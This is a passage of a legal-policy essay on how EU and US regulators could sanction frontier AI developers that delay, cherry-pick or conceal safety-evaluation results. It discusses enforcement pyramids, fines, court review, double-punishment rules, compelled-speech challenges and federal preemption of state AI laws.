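In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate only when a company doesn't cooperate. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators use it most, and above it come warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. A regulator moves back down once the company cooperates. Persuasion works partly because the company knows the regulator can eventually revoke its licence.

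This approach can help officials who don't know why a company hasn't disclosed information. On 16 March, for example, they can't yet tell the developer with honest doubts from the one protecting its launch. If the AI Office sends both a reminder, the developer with honest doubts can reply with the score and explain its doubts about the grading. The one protecting its launch may repeatedly ask for more time, but if it sends the score, officials have the information they wanted and can deal with the motive later.

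The evidence for the approach is mixed. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) studied inspections of Australian nursing homes and found that, two years later, compliance had improved where inspectors expressed disapproval but treated staff with respect. It had fallen where inspectors humiliated staff and, to a lesser extent, where they were simply tolerant. This supports firm persuasion, but the study tested how inspectors behave more than whether escalation works. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) tested the theory more directly on businesses that Australia's competition authority had investigated, and found only partial support.

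American workplace inspections suggest that penalties matter too. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff (2005) estimated that an inspection that led to a penalty reduced injuries at a factory by about 19% in the early 1980s. The effect had almost disappeared by the 1990s, so penalties may not keep working. But the American drug regulator's warnings about missing trial results seem to have worked without any fines.

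Escalation can also be too slow. Suppose the AI Office gives the example developer five days to answer a reminder and seven to answer a formal request, and the Commission then allows the minimum of 21 days for a reply to its preliminary findings. The Commission would have to wait 33 days before it could decide on a fine, and the developer would make €330 million in profit in that time at the rate assumed earlier. If the company has published the model's weights, the damage may be irreversible by then. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, made this objection in 2008. They argued that regulators of potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper layers.

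A regulator can answer much of the objection by escalating precautions and punishments separately. It can require temporary filters within days, yet send only a reminder as the first step toward punishment. The main exception is a small developer that the filters could ruin.

### A sanction for each version of the example

The company with *honest doubts* committed a serious breach but was little at fault, and asking it directly would probably have produced the score within days. The AI Office should therefore formally request the score and require filters until it arrives. Any fine from the Commission should be low. A fine at the same share of turnover as General Electric's for misleading merger officials would be about €10 million for this company.

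A company that delays disclosure to protect its launch is withholding information from officials on purpose, so a reminder is unlikely to work unless waiting also costs it money. The suitable sanction is a penalty for each further day of delay, followed by a fine that removes what the company gained before officials noticed.

The fine for reporting only favourable runs should be higher than the fine for filing nothing, because officials first have to discover that results are missing. Outside testers should also repeat the evaluation, since officials can't rely on the company to choose which results to report.

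Officials should punish concealment with the largest fine and bring charges against any manager who removed a test from the log. The chance of detection is low, so a fine on the company alone would deter too little. Officials should also restrict the model until outsiders have tested it.

| Version | Breach | Aim | Suitable sanction | Power available today | Power missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
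| Honest doubt | Late; negligent at most | Get the score now, with the doubts | Formal request, temporary filters, small fine or none | Article 91 request; interim measures in urgent cases | Presumption of danger; fixed discount for reporting one's own breach |
| Delay to protect the launch | Late; intentional | Make waiting unprofitable | Daily penalty and presumption of danger, then a fine | EU fine of up to €600 million; California penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Daily penalty; presumption of danger; crime of knowingly failing to report |
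| Only the favourable runs | Incomplete and misleading; probably intentional | Make a half-truth cost more than a gap | Higher fine, outside tests | Request for all runs; Article 92 evaluation; California's ban on misleading statements | Register of evaluations; clear EU fine for a misleading report that nobody requested |
| Concealment | False and withheld; intentional | Establish the truth; deter lies that are hard to detect | Largest fine, prosecution of the manager, restrictions until outsiders have tested the model | Articles 92, 93 and 101; general criminal law | Specific crime of hiding a safety result; register of evaluations |

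The EU powers in the table mostly let officials request information, run tests and impose penalties afterwards. Most of the missing powers would penalize silence while it continues or make it easier to notice.

New York can withhold a form of permission from large developers. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers company names, addresses, and certain owners and contacts, so a developer could file a complete statement while withholding every bad test result.

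### Combinations and conflicts

A daily penalty and a presumption of danger work better together than either does alone. In the earlier example, the presumed safeguards cost the developer €3 million a day. If the real score would have stopped sales, the company would still gain €7 million a day by hiding it. A daily penalty of €7 million would remove that gain. The maximum under EU merger control, about €2.7 million a day for this company, would still leave a gain of €4.3 million a day. But if the real score would only have led to the same safeguards, the presumption alone would remove the gain, and even a penalty of €2.7 million a day would make the company lose money by delaying further.

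The combination also helps the Commission to fine lying more heavily than lateness. With fines alone, it might need the whole €600 million maximum to take away the profit from a 60-day delay, and a company facing that fine for lateness would risk no larger one by lying as well. If other measures have already removed most of the profit, the Commission can reserve the highest fines for dishonesty.

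Criminal liability can discourage quick, candid reporting. Suppose a lawyer at the example developer realizes on 20 March that the company should have filed the score. If prosecutors could use the company's report against its managers, she might advise them to say nothing until each has their own lawyer. That could take three weeks, and the model would stay on sale during that time.

Lawmakers could promise not to use a prompt report against the individuals who made it, while still allowing charges for lying or destroying records. Without a deadline, the managers who delayed to protect the launch could sign their contracts, confess on 13 May and avoid punishment. The promise would therefore need a short deadline, counted from when someone discovers the breach, like the 21 days in the American environmental policy, and it should exclude anyone who chose to delay.

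Excluding late evidence has a similar drawback. A company that knows officials will ignore its late study has less reason to finish or send it, even if the results would help officials choose the right filters.

### Court review of Commission fines

A company fined by the Commission can challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. A challenge doesn't normally suspend the fine, but the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment. A company can ask the judges to lower a disproportionate fine even if it admits the breach.

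Court review of a fine can take many years. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. The General Court cancelled that fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the cancellation in 2024, fifteen years after the Commission's decision.

A fine can also fail because the Commission had no authority over the matter. In 2023 the Commission fined Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, €432 million for completing its purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail without waiting for approval. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the Commission had no authority to review the merger, and the Commission withdrew the fine. A developer fined over a model still being tested would probably make a similar argument, since lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models.

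Courts also review requests for information. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire sent to a cement maker because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The AI Office should therefore say clearly why it wants the example developer's biological tests, or the company may escape a fine for not answering.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any developer under Article 101, so no court had yet reviewed such a fine.

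### Two authorities and one delay

A company can break several laws by failing to report a single incident. Suppose the example developer's model leaks hospital patients' records, and the company tells nobody. It may owe the AI Office a serious-incident report and a data protection authority a breach notice, and both authorities can impose fines.

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The rule covers fines severe enough to count as criminal, whatever the law calls them. In *bpost* (2022), the postal regulator and the competition authority had both taken action against a Belgian postal company over its prices. The Court of Justice held that offences are the same if the facts are the same. Two authorities may still each punish the same facts if the laws pursue different aims, clear rules make the overlap predictable,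 the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate.

Which fine becomes final first can matter too. In 2016 Italy's consumer authority fined a Volkswagen company and its German parent €5 million over manipulated diesel emissions. They appealed, and a €1 billion fine that German prosecutors imposed on Volkswagen in 2018 became final first. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the Italian fine could not stand if it concerned the same facts, unless the two countries had coordinated. A company might therefore accept a small fine quickly in the hope of blocking a larger one elsewhere.

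In the hospital example, the authorities could reply that failing to send two different reports is two separate omissions. Their case would be weaker if both punished the same false statement. Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems, requires national authorities to consider fines that other authorities have already imposed. Article 101 lists no such factor, but the Charter still binds the Commission. No EU court has yet applied the rule against double punishment to an AI developer.

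The rule would not stop officials from combining a fine with temporary filters, because a genuine precaution is not a punishment. It also would not prevent a country from prosecuting the manager after the Commission had fined the company. The Court of Justice held in *Orsi* (2017), a tax case, that a company and its manager are different persons under the rule.

The Charter also gives no protection against penalties in the United States. The US ban on double jeopardy covers only criminal punishment, and it does not stop separate governments from prosecuting the same act. California, New York and the Commission could therefore each penalize the example developer for the same missing result.

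### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose facts connected with a commercial transaction. They apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech. Under this test, which few laws pass, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

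In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the company that runs the social network X challenged a California law on content moderation. The law required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled such posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment. A platform that defines hate speech takes a position on a controversial question, and the court did not regard taking such a position as commercial speech. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts.

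xAI has made a similar challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In early March 2026 the district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help consumers to choose between models, which makes them commercial speech. xAI also argued that the law would expose trade secrets and take its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge found the trade-secret claim too general, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without suing.

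The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and seemed sceptical of it, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Ten days later it had published no decision, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

A climate case may be more important for safety reports. On 9 November, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the same appeals court considered two California laws that require companies to report on their greenhouse gases and on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes three outcomes:

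- The state may require figures for a company's own emissions and for those from the energy it buys, because these are facts that investors use.
- It probably may not require figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, which other companies control.
- It probably may not require the reports on financial risk, because companies would have to make predictions and value judgments about a politically contested subject.

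These rulings are preliminary, and the judges were divided. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, Judge Bennett would have blocked the emissions reporting too, reasoning that information isn't commercial speech merely because it is useful to investors.

SB 53 requires some disclosures of each kind. "The model scored above our threshold on 1 March" is a fact about the example developer's own product, much like a figure for its own emissions. "The model could contribute to more than 50 deaths" is a prediction, and a developer could compare it with the climate-risk reports. California could reply that SB 53 requires the company only to summarize an assessment of its own product, under a framework the company wrote. That distinction seems reasonable, but none of these cases concerned SB 53, and a developer might still argue that catastrophic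 risk is a contested subject.

The court also suggested that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly instead of requiring companies to discuss them. The equivalent for AI might be mandatory outside testing or a limit on what a model may do, and developers may like either much less than a reporting requirement. Lawmakers could lower the legal risk by requiring scores, dates, methods and thresholds, and letting companies decide whether to make predictions. The ban on false statements is legally safer than the reporting duties, because the First Amendment gives little protection to deliberate lies about a product.

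### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but this normally takes an act of Congress or a rule an agency makes with authority from Congress. By late 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the state rules on frontier AI.

President Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine expects the federal government to argue that laws like the RAISE Act compel speech or burden interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly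 confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026 and in October merged it into a larger one, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The department and xAI each sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so a lawsuit can weaken a state law without a judgment. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would ever lead to a court ruling.

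In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act on a proposal that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than the general laws an attorney general might use instead.

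The proposal faced a sceptical Congress, where the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Industry groups still argue that differing state rules slow the adoption of AI. One, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The state laws already resemble each other closely, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI said at the time that it still preferred a single national standard.

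Federal law could also bring stronger sanctions. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It also included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For a 60-day delay, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million in California on the simplest count. Even so, $1 million a day is far below the €10 million a day that the example developer was assumed to earn.

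Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside review. As introduced in July, it would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in these areas. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

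In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan announced a different approach called floor preemption. Under it, states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

Courts might struggle to decide which of two laws protects people more. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. If a federal law allowed 15 days but fined developers $1 million for each day after that, New York would have the stricter deadline and the weaker penalty. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring a separate comparison of each duty and sanction, though developers would then have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

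Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need to reach a final vote, and the president can veto what passes. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about ten weeks before the example developer's release on 15 March, so California's and New York's disclosure duties would probably still apply on that day.
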